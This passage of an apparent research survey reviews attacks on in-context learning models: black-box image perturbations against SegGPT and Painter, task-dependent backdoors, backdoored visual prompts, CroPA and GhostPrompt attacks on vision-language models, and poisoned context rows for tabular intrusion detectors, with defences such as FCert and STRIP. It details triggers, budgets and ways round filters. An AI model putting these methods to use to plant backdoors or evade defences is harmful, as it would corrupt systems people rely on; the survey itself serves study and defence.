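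The other aim is to give separate objects the same colour, so that software that distinguishes objects by colour treats two people as one. The loss for this aim pulls every object pixel towards the average object colour in the clean output, and a second term penalises any remaining colour variation. For example, if the clean output shows one person in red and another of equal size in blue, the target is purple.

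Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate which changes help. They work on a coarse grid of 64 × 64 points with three colour values each, then enlarge it to the size of the photo. They randomly pick a small increase or decrease for each of the 12,288 values, then test the photo with this pattern added and with it subtracted. If adding gives a loss of 0.40 and subtracting gives 0.36, subtracting is better. Averaging the results over 32 such patterns gives a rough gradient. Each step takes 64 evaluations of the model, plus one to check the new photo, so the full 600-step search takes 39,000 evaluations per photo.

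### The photo as its own demonstration

During the search, the attacker needs a stand-in for the unknown demonstration. Hu and colleagues run the unaltered photo through the system once and use the photo and its output as the stand-in. They argue that using a different photo and its segmentation would let the search exploit that example's particular content, colours and layout, which the later demonstration won't share.

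They tested Painter and SegGPT on 200 COCO photos of everyday scenes, each showing at least two people. They also tested ConText and ConTextV, which segment writing, on 50 photos from the HierText dataset. Each setting had ten demonstrations that the search did not use. In a paired comparison, both versions of the attack started from the same clean output and had the same number of evaluations, so only the stand-in differed. The table shows the fraction of object pixels still visible after the fading attack.

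| Model and task | Photo's own output as stand-in | Random stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| SegGPT, individual objects | 0.155 | 0.918 |
| SegGPT, categories | 0.364 | 0.792 |
| Painter, individual objects | 0.460 | 0.627 |
| Painter, categories | 0.293 | 0.404 |
| ConText, writing | 0.522 | 0.784 |
| ConTextV, writing | 0.613 | 0.833 |

The improvement may occur because a photo's own output is an unusually helpful demonstration, since it gives the answer for an almost identical photo. An alteration that succeeds despite this help can't depend on a poor match between the two photos, so it may also succeed with less helpful demonstrations.

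SegGPT's training may add to the effect. When the task was to separate individual objects, both photos in each training sample were transformed versions of the same image. For categories, this was true only half of the time, and the photo's own output also helped less. Painter's colours depend little on the demonstration, which could explain why the values in its two columns are closer. Hu and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

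### Controls and limits

In separate runs on SegGPT, the fading attack left 14.8% of the pixels visible when the task was to separate objects and 29.3% when it was to mark categories. Random noise of the same maximum size left 98.7% and 98.8% visible, so almost all of the effect comes from the attack's search for a perturbation.

Hu and colleagues also tried a search whose target was the exact output, pixel by pixel, of a successfully altered photo. It left 99.9% and 99.2% of the pixels visible. They take this as evidence that exact targets are unsuitable. The result is puzzling, though, because the output in the objects' region is mostly background after a successful fading attack, so the two searches should have had nearly the same target.

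With separate objects, the average also hides large differences between photos. The median was 0.002, so at least half of the photos lost practically every object pixel, while others kept many. With categories, the median was 0.297, close to the average.

Other changes to the demonstration gave some protection. With a new set of colours, the visible fraction rose from 0.148 to 0.355 for separate objects, but only from 0.293 to 0.322 for categories. When the attacker had prepared the photo for one of these tasks and the system performed the other, the visible fraction was about 0.53. The unseen demonstrations were still quite similar to the attacked photos, because all the COCO images came from the same collection of pictures of people.

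Adding demonstrations barely helped. With three instead of one, the visible fraction fell to 0.108 for separate objects and rose to 0.333 for categories. In the text attacks described earlier, clean demonstrations could offset altered ones, but here every demonstration is already clean. SegGPT mainly combines demonstrations by processing the query with each one and averaging the query's internal features after every attention layer. Every copy of the query contains the altered photo, so averaging can't remove the alteration.

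The merging attack was less complete. On SegGPT, it reduced the number of separate objects by 33% and merged 40% of object pairs. Only 24% of the original objects still had a counterpart that overlapped them by at least half. On Painter, it reduced the number of separate objects by 27% and merged 21% of pairs, but only 6% of the original objects had such a counterpart. The attack on Painter therefore seems to have distorted the objects' shapes more than it merged them.

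### Corrupting automatically labelled data

Labelling photos by hand is slow, so developers sometimes have a large model label them and then train a smaller, faster model on the results. An attacker who contributes photos to such a dataset could damage the smaller model without access to it.

Hu and colleagues tested this with Autodistill, a public labelling tool. They used SegGPT to label 120 photos for training YOLO-seg, a model that detects and outlines objects. They measured the trained detector's mAP50, which averages precision over different confidence thresholds and counts a detection as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 50%. The mAP50 was 0.761 with clean photos and fell to 0.281 when the fading attack had corrupted 30% of them.

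The fall is large for 36 altered photos, but missing labels do more harm than missing photos. If an altered photo shows two people and the label shows none, the detector learns that people are background. Training a detector on only the 84 clean photos would have helped separate this effect from the loss of data, but Hu and colleagues don't report that control. They also don't compare the result with deleting the same number of labels by hand.

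The validation set had only 30 photos, so a few difficult ones could shift the score noticeably. Results from small training sets also tend to vary between runs, and no spread across runs is reported. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size may not hold for a dataset of thousands of photos.

Another limit is the number of evaluations required. Altering 36 photos at the full budget takes about 1.4 million evaluations, or almost 11 hours per photo at one evaluation per second. A commercial service could charge for these evaluations or notice thousands of nearly identical photos. Stopping after 200 steps, or 13,000 evaluations, left about half of the object pixels visible.

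These obstacles matter less if the attacker can run the model privately. Painter and SegGPT are publicly available, so an attacker who knows that a system uses one of them could search on their own copy, using real gradients to save time. The attack's restriction to queries matters most when the model is secret. Hu and colleagues saved each altered photo as a PNG file, which preserves pixels exactly, and reloaded it before testing. They report no tests with JPEG compression, which might weaken the alteration.

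### Backdoors that depend on the task

An attacker who can tamper with the model doesn't need to search. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a pretrained Painter-type model. Their attacker downloads the model, trains it further on poisoned data and shares it again. Later, the attacker controls only the query photo, while the victim supplies a clean demonstration.

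The trigger was a green square in the corner of the query photo, and the attacker wanted an entirely green output. In the task-specific form, the attacker poisons data from one task, such as segmentation, and the trigger should then take effect only when the demonstration calls for that task. In text models, poisoned demonstrations or tampered weights can link a trigger to a label, but here the demonstration also helps determine whether the backdoor activates.

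The table shows how three such backdoored models performed on photos with the trigger. PSNR measures how closely a restored photo matches the correct one, and higher is better.

| Task tested | Original model, no trigger | Segmentation backdoor | Low-light backdoor | Rain-removal backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category segmentation (mean IoU) | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Single-object segmentation (mean IoU) | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
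| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Brightening dark photos (PSNR) | 22.3 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
| Rain removal (PSNR) | 27.0 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 11.9 |
| Noise removal (PSNR) | 22.9 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 15.1 |

The segmentation backdoor clearly works, because the same green square did almost no harm to segmentation in the other two models. But the backdoor also ruined depth estimates and single-object segmentation, so it was not specific to its task. Abad and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely on related features. They also describe no training examples that pair the trigger with a different task and a correct output, which might have taught the model to distinguish between the tasks.

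Collateral damage on the three restoration tasks is harder to judge because Abad and colleagues did not report how the original model performed on photos with the square. Some of the loss may come from the square itself, which hides part of the photo that even an untampered model can't reliably restore. If the square covers 10% of the picture and differs from the scene by half the brightness range, leaving it in place would be enough to reduce PSNR to about 16.

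On clean photos, the segmentation backdoor lowered the segmentation score from 0.49 to 0.48, so a user who tested only that task would notice nothing. A broader test might raise suspicion, because the score on single-object segmentation, which the model was not trained on, fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

Abad and colleagues stress that 121 poisoned photos, or 0.06% of the model's original training data, are enough to plant a backdoor. That figure is for the low-light backdoor, whose dataset has only 485 photos. In each case, the attacker poisoned about 25% of the chosen task's dataset, which meant 5,000 photos for segmentation.

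### A backdoor for every task

In the task-agnostic form, the attacker poisons two tasks in sequence so that the model may learn to associate the trigger with a green output, whatever task the demonstration shows. Poisoning segmentation and then low-light enhancement reduced the scores for triggered segmentation to 0.02 and for single-object segmentation to zero. The largest effect was on depth estimation, where poisoning segmentation and then rain removal raised the relative error from 0.08 to 1.17. The paper describes this effect as up to 13 times worse performance.

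Poisoning more than one task can produce a backdoor that works on every task, but whether it does depends heavily on which tasks are combined, and also on their order. A model poisoned on low-light enhancement and rain removal still scored 0.48 on segmentation and 0.72 on single objects with the trigger present. Poisoning low-light enhancement before segmentation made the backdoor effective on every task, but it cut clean segmentation from 0.49 to 0.37 and clean rain removal from 27.0 to 15.7, drops that a user would probably notice.

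### Changing the demonstration or retraining the model

Abad and colleagues tested 485 alternative demonstrations to find one that would protect the low-light model against its backdoor, but PSNR on triggered photos varied only from 7.2 to 7.5. Any demonstration that defines the task correctly also supplies the context in which the backdoor works. They do not explain why these values are lower than the 12.8 in their main test.

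Retraining the model on clean data helped more but was unreliable. Before retraining, the trigger cut the segmentation score by 89.8%. After five passes through the full dataset of 20,000 photos, it still cut the score by 73.5%. Retraining on only 1% or 10% of the data had almost no effect.

Retraining weakened the backdoor on the simpler tasks but didn't remove it, although the paper says it did. In its own figures, the PSNR loss for rain removal fell from 56% to 30%. For low-light enhancement it fell only from 42% to 39%, perhaps because five passes through 485 photos change the model very little. These tests also assumed that the user knew which task the attacker had targeted. When the user instead retrained a model with a rain-removal backdoor on segmentation data, the PSNR loss was still 51%.

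### Should a model follow its demonstration less closely?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model whose output depends less on the demonstration may resist attacks better, but would also adapt less well to legitimate new tasks. For instance, a user who colours only the damaged leaves in a demonstration needs the model to segment damaged leaves, even if its training favours whole plants.

Their own results raise doubts about whether depending less on the demonstration makes a model safer. Painter depends less on it than SegGPT does, yet lost more of its object pixels in the category task (0.293 remained, compared with 0.364). With a random stand-in for the demonstration, the attack worked better on Painter in both tasks. If a model gives similar outputs with different demonstrations, an alteration found with one should work more easily with others. Ignoring the demonstration would protect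 against altered examples, but this attack alters the query.

*Toward Robust In-Context Segmentation via Concept Guidance* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2026) presents a method that depends less on the demonstration's appearance while still following its meaning. A multimodal language model generates short descriptions of the marked region, such as the name of an object. The system checks how well SAM3, a segmentation model that accepts phrases, finds the marked region from each description, and whether SAM3 detects the same thing in the query. It then segments the query using the best description and boxes that mark likely matches.

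With one demonstration, this method scored 72.3 on COCO-20i, a benchmark of segmentation from examples, compared with 56.1 for SegGPT. Chen and colleagues also report that its results vary much less with the choice of demonstration, but they designed it to handle ordinary variation in examples, not attacks. An altered query photo would still reach SAM3 and could also affect the choice of description. The method outputs a mask, so the attacks on SegGPT's colours would need new objectives.

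Hu and colleagues propose three further defences but do not test them. One is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered photos. As with the linear models, this might help, but it could lower accuracy on clean photos.

Another check is to compare the output with one produced from a trusted demonstration. This could reveal a backdoor tied to one task if the trusted demonstration calls for a related task that the backdoor leaves intact. It is less promising against the fading attack, which works across demonstrations, so both outputs might show an empty scene. Checking with a different kind of model, such as an ordinary person detector, seems more likely to reveal the missing people, unless the alteration also affects that model.

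The third is automatic inspection of the output, with human review for high-risk labels. An entirely green picture is easy to catch. An empty segmentation is suspicious if every photo should contain a person, but normal in footage from a street camera. Merged objects are even harder to detect without knowing how many objects there should be. Reviewing a random sample of labels by hand would take little extra work. If 30% of the labels were corrupted, a sample of ten would include at least one bad label about 97% of the time.

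## Image classifiers and vision-language models steered by prompts

Painter and SegGPT output images, while many other image models output a label or a sentence. Developers can adapt these other models to a new task without retraining them by adding a learned pattern to every image, comparing new images with a few labelled ones, or putting image-text examples in the prompt. Each method gives an attacker something different to alter, and only the last is in-context learning.

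### Three ways to adapt a fixed model

A visual prompt is a pattern of pixels, often a frame around the edge, that the developer adds to every image the model receives. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. A frame 30 pixels wide on an image of 224 × 224 pixels covers 46% of the picture and holds about 70,000 adjustable values. The developer also maps the model's original categories to new ones, so category 1 might now stand for "automobile". Like prompt-based fine-tuning, this method uses the labelled examples only during training, so it is not in-context learning.

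In few-shot classification by feature comparison, the model only turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The developer collects a few labelled pictures per class and assigns a new picture to the class whose vectors are closest to its own. As with in-context learning, no weights change, and an attacker can poison the labelled pictures much as they would poison demonstrations. But the method is at most closely related to in-context learning, because the model processes each picture separately and a formula outside the model compares the vectors.

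A vision-language model accepts images and text in the same prompt and replies in text. A user can show it several images, each with a question and an answer, and then ask about a new image. This is in-context learning, with the image-text pairs as demonstrations.

### A backdoor in a learned visual prompt

Training a good visual prompt takes effort, so a customer might pay a service to do it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied what a malicious service could do. The customer uploads labelled images and receives a frame to use with a publicly available model. The service takes 5% of the images, adds a small black-and-white patch to a corner of each and changes their labels to one the attacker has chosen. It then looks for the frame $w$ that minimises

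$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(M,w,x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',t)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(M,w,x'),t)\big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels $y$ on ordinary images $x$, and the second rewards the attacker's label $t$ on images $x'$ with the patch. $M$ is the fixed model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack does not change the model, and the customer never receives the patched images, so the customer could not find the attack by checking the model or the images.

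The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and the other three are image classifiers.

| Model | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| BiT-M | 61.9% | 62.5% | 100% |
| ResNeXt | 64.2% | 63.1% | 99.5% |
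| CLIP | 92.9% | 93.0% | 100% |

On satellite images and house numbers, the attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. With a clean prompt, the patch led to the attacker's label on only 9% to 21% of images. The patch probably didn't cause even those results, since about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to any given class.

The position of the patch mattered much more than it usually does for backdoors. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded almost every time when the patch overlapped the frame, 84% of the time when it was 26 pixels away and 18% when it was 54 pixels away. Of the four models, only CLIP remained vulnerable to a patch in the centre. The other three are convolutional networks, which first combine neighbouring pixels, so a distant patch may have less chance to interact with the frame. The attacker can largely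 overcome this by optimising the patch's pattern along with the frame. A patch in the centre then succeeded 62% of the time on ResNet-50 and at least 93% on the others.

Huang and colleagues tested seven defences and judged all of them ineffective or impractical. That seems harsh for STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and rejects it if the model's answer barely changes. STRIP let through at most 1.4% of images with the patch and rejected at most 3.7% of clean ones. However, an attacker could evade it more often by accepting a less reliable backdoor. STRIP let through 87% of images with a patch that succeeded 62% of the time on ResNet-50.

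A detector that examined only the frame told clean prompts from backdoored ones with 100% accuracy, but it needed about 60 example prompts to train stably. Huang and colleagues argue that a customer who could produce that many would not need the service. However, a prompt marketplace could train one detector for all its customers. That detector would have to cover many models and tasks, but the prompts in this test all came from CLIP and CIFAR-10.

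Cleaning each image with a denoising network cut the attack's success rate to below 5%, but it also cut CLIP's clean accuracy from 93% to 41%. Pruning the frame (deleting its weakest pixels) hurt accuracy on the three image classifiers before it stopped the attack. CLIP performed best of all the models with a visual prompt, but the user could delete its whole frame and keep nearly all of the accuracy.

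### FCert: discarding the extreme distances

Few-shot classification is vulnerable to clean-label attacks. In a feature collision attack, for example, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a cat until its feature vector nearly matches that of a chosen dog photo. The picture still looks like a cat, but the dog photo is now very close in feature space to an example of the wrong class.

Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, presented a classifier with a guarantee against any alteration of a limited number of examples. For each class $c$, it measures the distance from the query's feature vector to those of the $K$ examples and sorts the distances from smallest to largest, $d_1^c$ to $d_K^c$. It then discards the $K'$ smallest and $K'$ largest and averages the rest:

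$$R^{c}=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^{c}.$$

The query gets the label of the class with the smallest $R^c$.

Suppose the query is a dog, the distances to five dog pictures are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to five cat pictures are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The average distances are 3 and 8, so the answer is "dog". An attacker who replaces the closest dog picture with one at distance 1,000 raises the dog average to 202.8, and the answer becomes "cat". FCert with $K'=2$ discards the two smallest and two largest distances for each class and keeps the middle one. After the same attack, the dog distances are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, so the middle one is 4. The middle cat distance is 8, so the answer stays "dog". Increasing the replacement's distance further would not change this.

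The attacker can also lower the cat distances by replacing the farthest cat picture with one very close to the query. The table shows the worst the attacker can do in this example.

| Altered pictures in each class | Highest possible dog score | Lowest possible cat score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |

The dog score stays lower in every row, so altering two pictures per class cannot change the answer. With three altered pictures out of five, the attacker controls the middle distance and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on how far apart the classes are. If every cat distance were 2 smaller, the answer would still be safe against one altered picture per class (dog 4, cat 5) but not against two (dog 5, cat 4). Wang and colleagues prove that this limit is tight, meaning that some attack with one more altered picture than the certified number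 produces a wrong answer or a tie.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee covers a given number of altered examples. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that alters that many examples. The paper presents it as curves without exact values. In these curves, FCert has higher certified accuracy than existing certified methods. Its certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy of two common few-shot classifiers under one specific attack. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as those classifiers. Small differences between methods mean little because the standard tests used only 100 pictures each.

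One test with exact figures measured accuracy under a specific attack. The test used 15 bird species with 15 examples each and discarded the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98.0% without poisoning, 94.0% with four altered pictures per class, 53.6% with six and 0% with eight. The guarantee can cover at most five altered pictures per class in this setting, and accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit. A different attack might do more damage with four pictures, so these are not certified accuracies.

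FCert adds almost no computing time, and it also worked on text, using feature vectors from Google and OpenAI services. But its guarantee covers only tampering with the examples, not with the query or the model that computes the features. Reviewers at the conference also questioned how often an attacker could realistically poison a handful of examples. The risk is small for a user who personally takes five photos per class, and greater for one who downloads them from the internet.

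### One altered image for many questions

FCert's guarantee depends on comparing examples one at a time. A vision-language model processes the images, questions and demonstrations together, so no similar formula limits the influence of each part. An attacker who controls one part may be able to override the others.

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, looked for an image alteration that makes a model give a chosen answer, usually "unknown", whatever the user asks. An altered image could sabotage a system, but a person could also use one to stop others from extracting private details from a photo.

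An alteration optimised for one question rarely works for others. The obvious remedy is to optimise it for ten questions at once, but adding more questions after that brought little improvement. The CroPA method therefore also alters the questions during the search, in the direction that makes the attack harder:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\max_{\delta_t}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_v+\delta_v,\;x_t+\delta_t),\,T\big).$$

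Here $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ is the question in the model's internal numerical form, $T$ is the target answer, and $\delta_v$ and $\delta_t$ are the changes to the image and the question. The attacker needs the model's gradients. After the search, the attacker discards $\delta_t$ and keeps the altered image, which should work with ordinary questions.

Luo and colleagues ran their main tests on OpenFlamingo-9B, an open model that accepts image-text demonstrations. They built the altered images without demonstrations, then tested them with zero and two demonstrations. An attack counted as successful only if the model answered exactly "unknown".

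| Task | Ten fixed questions, no demonstrations | CroPA, no demonstrations | CroPA, two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 67% | 92% | 84% |
| Questions about the specific image | 86% | 98% | 96% |
| Classification | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Captioning | 31% | 34% | 26% |
| Overall | 62% | 74% | 70% |

Two clean demonstrations lowered the overall attack success rate by only 4 points, and success on classification rose. Luo and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the search and the test using different prompts. If they are right, an attacker might recover the loss by including demonstrations in the search. An attack also counts as failed when the model moves from "unknown" to another wrong answer, so the figures do not show that the demonstrations helped the model read the altered image correctly.

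However, the attack's success rate was close to zero when the attacker reused an alteration on a different image or on a model with a very different design. It was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related models. An attacker would therefore need gradients from the target model or a closely related one, and would have to run a new search for each image.

### One suffix for many images

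In *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a fixed string of words to a prompt template and shares the template online. Other people then use it with their own images. The string is a universal trigger that has to work across images instead of texts.

GhostPrompt's search also reverses CroPA's, in that the attacker alters the training images to make the current suffix less effective, then adjusts the suffix to work on those harder images. In a test on one model, this worked better than adding data. A search with 1,000 ordinary images soon stopped improving at a relatively low success rate, while GhostPrompt, which uses only 20 images by default, reached a much higher one.

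Zeng and colleagues tested four open models on COCO images. The table gives the success rates for two target answers, along with the best rate that any of eight other methods reached for "Yes".

| Model | Target "Yes" | Best other method, "Yes" | Target "too late" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 64% | 43% | 58% |
| BLIP-2 | 60% | 42% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 55% | 38% | 51% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 36% | 33% | 34% |

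"Yes" is a poor target for measuring an attack because many questions about an image already have that answer. "Too late" is more convincing because a model would hardly ever output it by chance, and its success rates were nearly as high as those for "Yes". On LLaVA, however, GhostPrompt was only slightly better than the strongest alternative. All four models date from 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current systems, even though the paper is more recent.

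The attack still succeeded on MiniGPT-4 more than 50% of the time when the defender added warnings to the prompt or split the text into different tokens. A perplexity filter reduced the success rate to 12.7%, but the attacker could raise it to 45.9% by repeating the harmless part of the prompt before the suffix. Repetition makes the prompt more predictable on average, which suggests that a filter should score short stretches separately. Adversarial training lowered the success rate from about 60% to 20%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 92% to 65%, which few developers would accept.

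GhostPrompt optimised the text in a prompt until it overrode the image, and CroPA optimised the image until it overrode the text. These attacks show what vision-language models can be pushed to do, but not whether they normally rely more on text or on images.

### Do these models learn from demonstrated images?

An ordinary accuracy test can't easily answer this question either. If demonstrations raise a model's score, the model may have learned what to look for in an image, or only that the answer should be a single number. Researchers disagree about which happens. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found learning from image demonstrations lagged behind learning from text. But some of those studies used tasks such as calling every lion a "dog", which a model can solve by replacing one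 word with another. Others chose demonstrations only loosely related to the query, which could teach little beyond the format.

Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of learning with images that contradict what a model would expect. A model asked how many legs a peacock has can count them or recall that birds have two. Both methods work on an ordinary picture, but only counting works on one edited to show three legs. The benchmark has 650 ordinary and 510 contradictory images, covering leg counts, colours, traffic-sign shapes, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects. Where possible, the demonstrations included each answer equally often, so a model could not gain by learning which answer was most common.

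With 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion weights, improved by 27.2 percentage points on contradictory images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on contradictory images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the format, because learning the format should help on both kinds of image. Ordinary images left little room for improvement, since the models already did well on them without demonstrations, but that also means the models already knew the format.

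Smaller models behaved differently. The table shows the change in accuracy on contradictory images, in percentage points.

| Task | 8 billion weights | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

On shape and relative position, the 8-billion-weight model improved more on ordinary images than on contradictory ones, as one would expect if it mainly learned the format. Shuffling the demonstrations' labels also made little difference to the small models. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about the models they describe. Four other models of about 30 billion weights improved by 11.5 to 30.3 points, but Wang and colleagues pooled the results for the two kinds of image, so these figures can't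 show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

To find out why the models made mistakes, the researchers blocked the parts of the image that the model associated with the expected answer, such as those that identify the animal as a peacock. Without demonstrations, blocking them raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, more than blocking the same number of random parts did. Demonstrations shifted the model's attention away from the same parts. The blocking experiment is good evidence that the expected answer interferes with counting, but weaker evidence that demonstrations work by removing that interference.

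Demonstrations did not reliably teach abilities that the models lacked. In counting 8 to 16 simple shapes, the gains varied with the number of shapes, and demonstrations made the results worse for some numbers. Demonstrations also lowered the two larger models' accuracy at counting the legs of ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points. After several pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, the models may have become less likely to give the usual answer even when it was correct.

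### Where an attacker would gain control

If a model mostly follows text and format, an attacker gains little by altering the demonstration images. The instruction, the written answers and the template are better targets, and a suffix like GhostPrompt's needs no demonstrations. The small Qwen3-VL models seem to behave much like this. Shuffling the labels has little effect on them, which suggests that mislabelled demonstrations would do little harm, although good ones would also help less.

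If a model does learn from demonstrated images, whoever chooses the images can influence what it learns. Suppose every demonstration shows an ordinary animal, correctly labelled with its number of legs. Both "count the legs" and "recall the usual number" fit these examples, just as two rules fit the examples in the clean-label attack on film reviews. An attacker could leave out the unusual animals that would show which rule is right. Labelling a three-legged peacock "2" would push the model towards the wrong rule more directly, but a reviewer could spot the false label. Larger models might be more vulnerable to both attacks, because they make more use of what the demonstrations show.

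These are predictions, because Wang and colleagues did not test any attacks. CroPA alters only the query image and GhostPrompt alters only the text, so neither measures the effect of poisoned image-text demonstrations. The multimodal jailbreaks described earlier did use harmful demonstrations, but they were meant to produce forbidden content rather than wrong answers about an image.

A defender could adapt one of the older certified methods that FCert outperformed. That method divides the examples into separate groups, makes a prediction from each group and takes a majority vote, so one bad example can change only one vote. A vision-language model would need a separate run for each group, with fewer demonstrations in each run. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, so this defense could reduce the accuracy gained from demonstrations.

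## Tabular models and network intrusion detection

A tabular foundation model applies in-context learning to tables. The demonstrations are labelled rows, often thousands of them, and the query is a new row. Attack studies have focused on two model families, TabICL and Prior Labs' TabPFN.

In intrusion detection, each row might describe one network flow (the packets exchanged in one connection) by its duration, number of packets and average packet length, with the label "benign" or "malicious". When a new kind of attack appears, the operator can add labelled examples to the table and the model will use them in its next prediction, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining first. Anyone else who can write to the table can influence predictions just as quickly.

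*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) mentions credit scoring and disease diagnosis as common uses of tabular models, so an altered row could also affect a loan or a diagnosis. *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (2026) evaluates TabPFN-2.5 on records from household and industrial devices and notes that evidence for this use is still limited.

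### From labelled rows to a prediction

Developers pretrain these models mostly on synthetic tables, so that they learn to infer labels from rows in general. In use, the model turns each row into a list of numbers. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) describes how, in TabPFN, the context rows then attend to one another and the query row attends to the context rows.

The two families differ in how they reach the final answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among the labels of the context rows, weighted by attention. If two malicious flows get weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and the benign flows share the remaining 0.3, the model gives "malicious" a probability of 70%. When the researchers made all the weights equal in the layer where the vote takes place, accuracy fell from 87% to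 49%, the same as always choosing the most common class.

TabICLv2 behaves more as if it averages the rows of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the query. This rule alone scored 85.4% across 49 datasets, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

In the voting example, an attacker could add a row that closely resembles the query and label it "benign". If that row receives half the total weight and the other weights shrink in proportion, the vote for "malicious" falls from 70% to 35%. In practice, the difference between the two families turned out to be small, although a class average looks harder to manipulate because one row among 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of it.

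### Four attacks on two intrusion datasets

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa et al., 2026) compares four attacks on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL using two datasets. CIC-IDS2017 contains benign and malicious network flows. N-BaIoT contains normal traffic from internet-connected devices and traffic from two families of botnet malware. Each run used 2,000 context rows, split equally between the classes, and 1,000 separate test rows. The researchers ran every setting with five random seeds.

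They first removed duplicate rows and any column that alone could separate the classes with more than 97% accuracy. Even so, the models labelled more than 99% of the test rows correctly without an attack.

In the backdoor attack, the attacker adds a marker to a few context rows and labels those rows "benign". The marker sets selected features to ten standard deviations above their mean. The attacker later adds the same marker to a malicious flow, and the attack succeeds if the model classifies that flow as benign. The table compares this attack with two others, described below, that use no marker.

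| Attack and measure | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in 10 rows: attack success | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Label flipping at 20%: clean accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Genuine boundary rows at 20%: clean accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ten rows are only 0.5% of the context. With 40 or more altered rows, the backdoor succeeded every time on CIC-IDS2017, and clean accuracy stayed above 99.8% even with 400 altered rows. Which columns held the marker made little difference.

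Nassiri and colleagues also tested an unaltered context, but they do not report how often the marker alone made TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL miss an attack. The marker's extreme values might confuse these models even without poisoned rows. The equivalent test of ICLAttack, the backdoor in film-review demonstrations, ruled this out for the text models.

Label flipping relabels malicious rows as "benign" without changing their features. Accuracy stayed above 99% at the 10% level. At the 20% level (at least 200 wrong labels), TabPFN-2.5 still lost very little, while TabICL lost over 11 percentage points, with wide variation between runs. Overall accuracy may understate the danger. If half of the test flows were malicious and every error was a missed attack, an accuracy of 88.2% would mean about 24% of attacks got through.

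The backdoor probably needs far fewer rows than random mislabelling because nothing in the context contradicts it. Every row with the marker is labelled "benign", whereas a randomly mislabelled row usually has correctly labelled neighbours that can outweigh it.

### Choosing only genuine rows

In the clean-label attack, the attacker can't alter or invent anything and can only influence which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. Nassiri and colleagues gave each row $x_i$ a score equal to its distance from the nearest row of the other class:

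$$d_i = \min_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2 .$$

The attacker fills up to 20% of the context with the lowest-scoring rows, taking equal numbers from each class. These rows lie near the boundary between benign and malicious traffic and might blur it. They caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even on the 10% of test rows closest to the other class.

The attack may have been too weak to reveal much. At least 1,600 of the 2,000 rows were still a random, balanced sample, which is plenty for a task where the models make almost no errors. Correctly labelled rows near the boundary may also help a model, since they show where the boundary is.

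The researchers also calculated the score before putting the features on a common scale, so a column with values in the millions would count far more than one with values between 0 and 1. The models received the rescaled features, so the selected rows may not have been the closest ones on that scale.

The attacker in Li and colleagues' context hijacking also used only truthful examples, but placed them right next to a known query, while Nassiri and colleagues' attacker had no particular query in mind. Nassiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one strategy and suggest testing selection by time, device or class balance. For instance, an attacker who left out every example of one botnet might impair detection of that botnet more.

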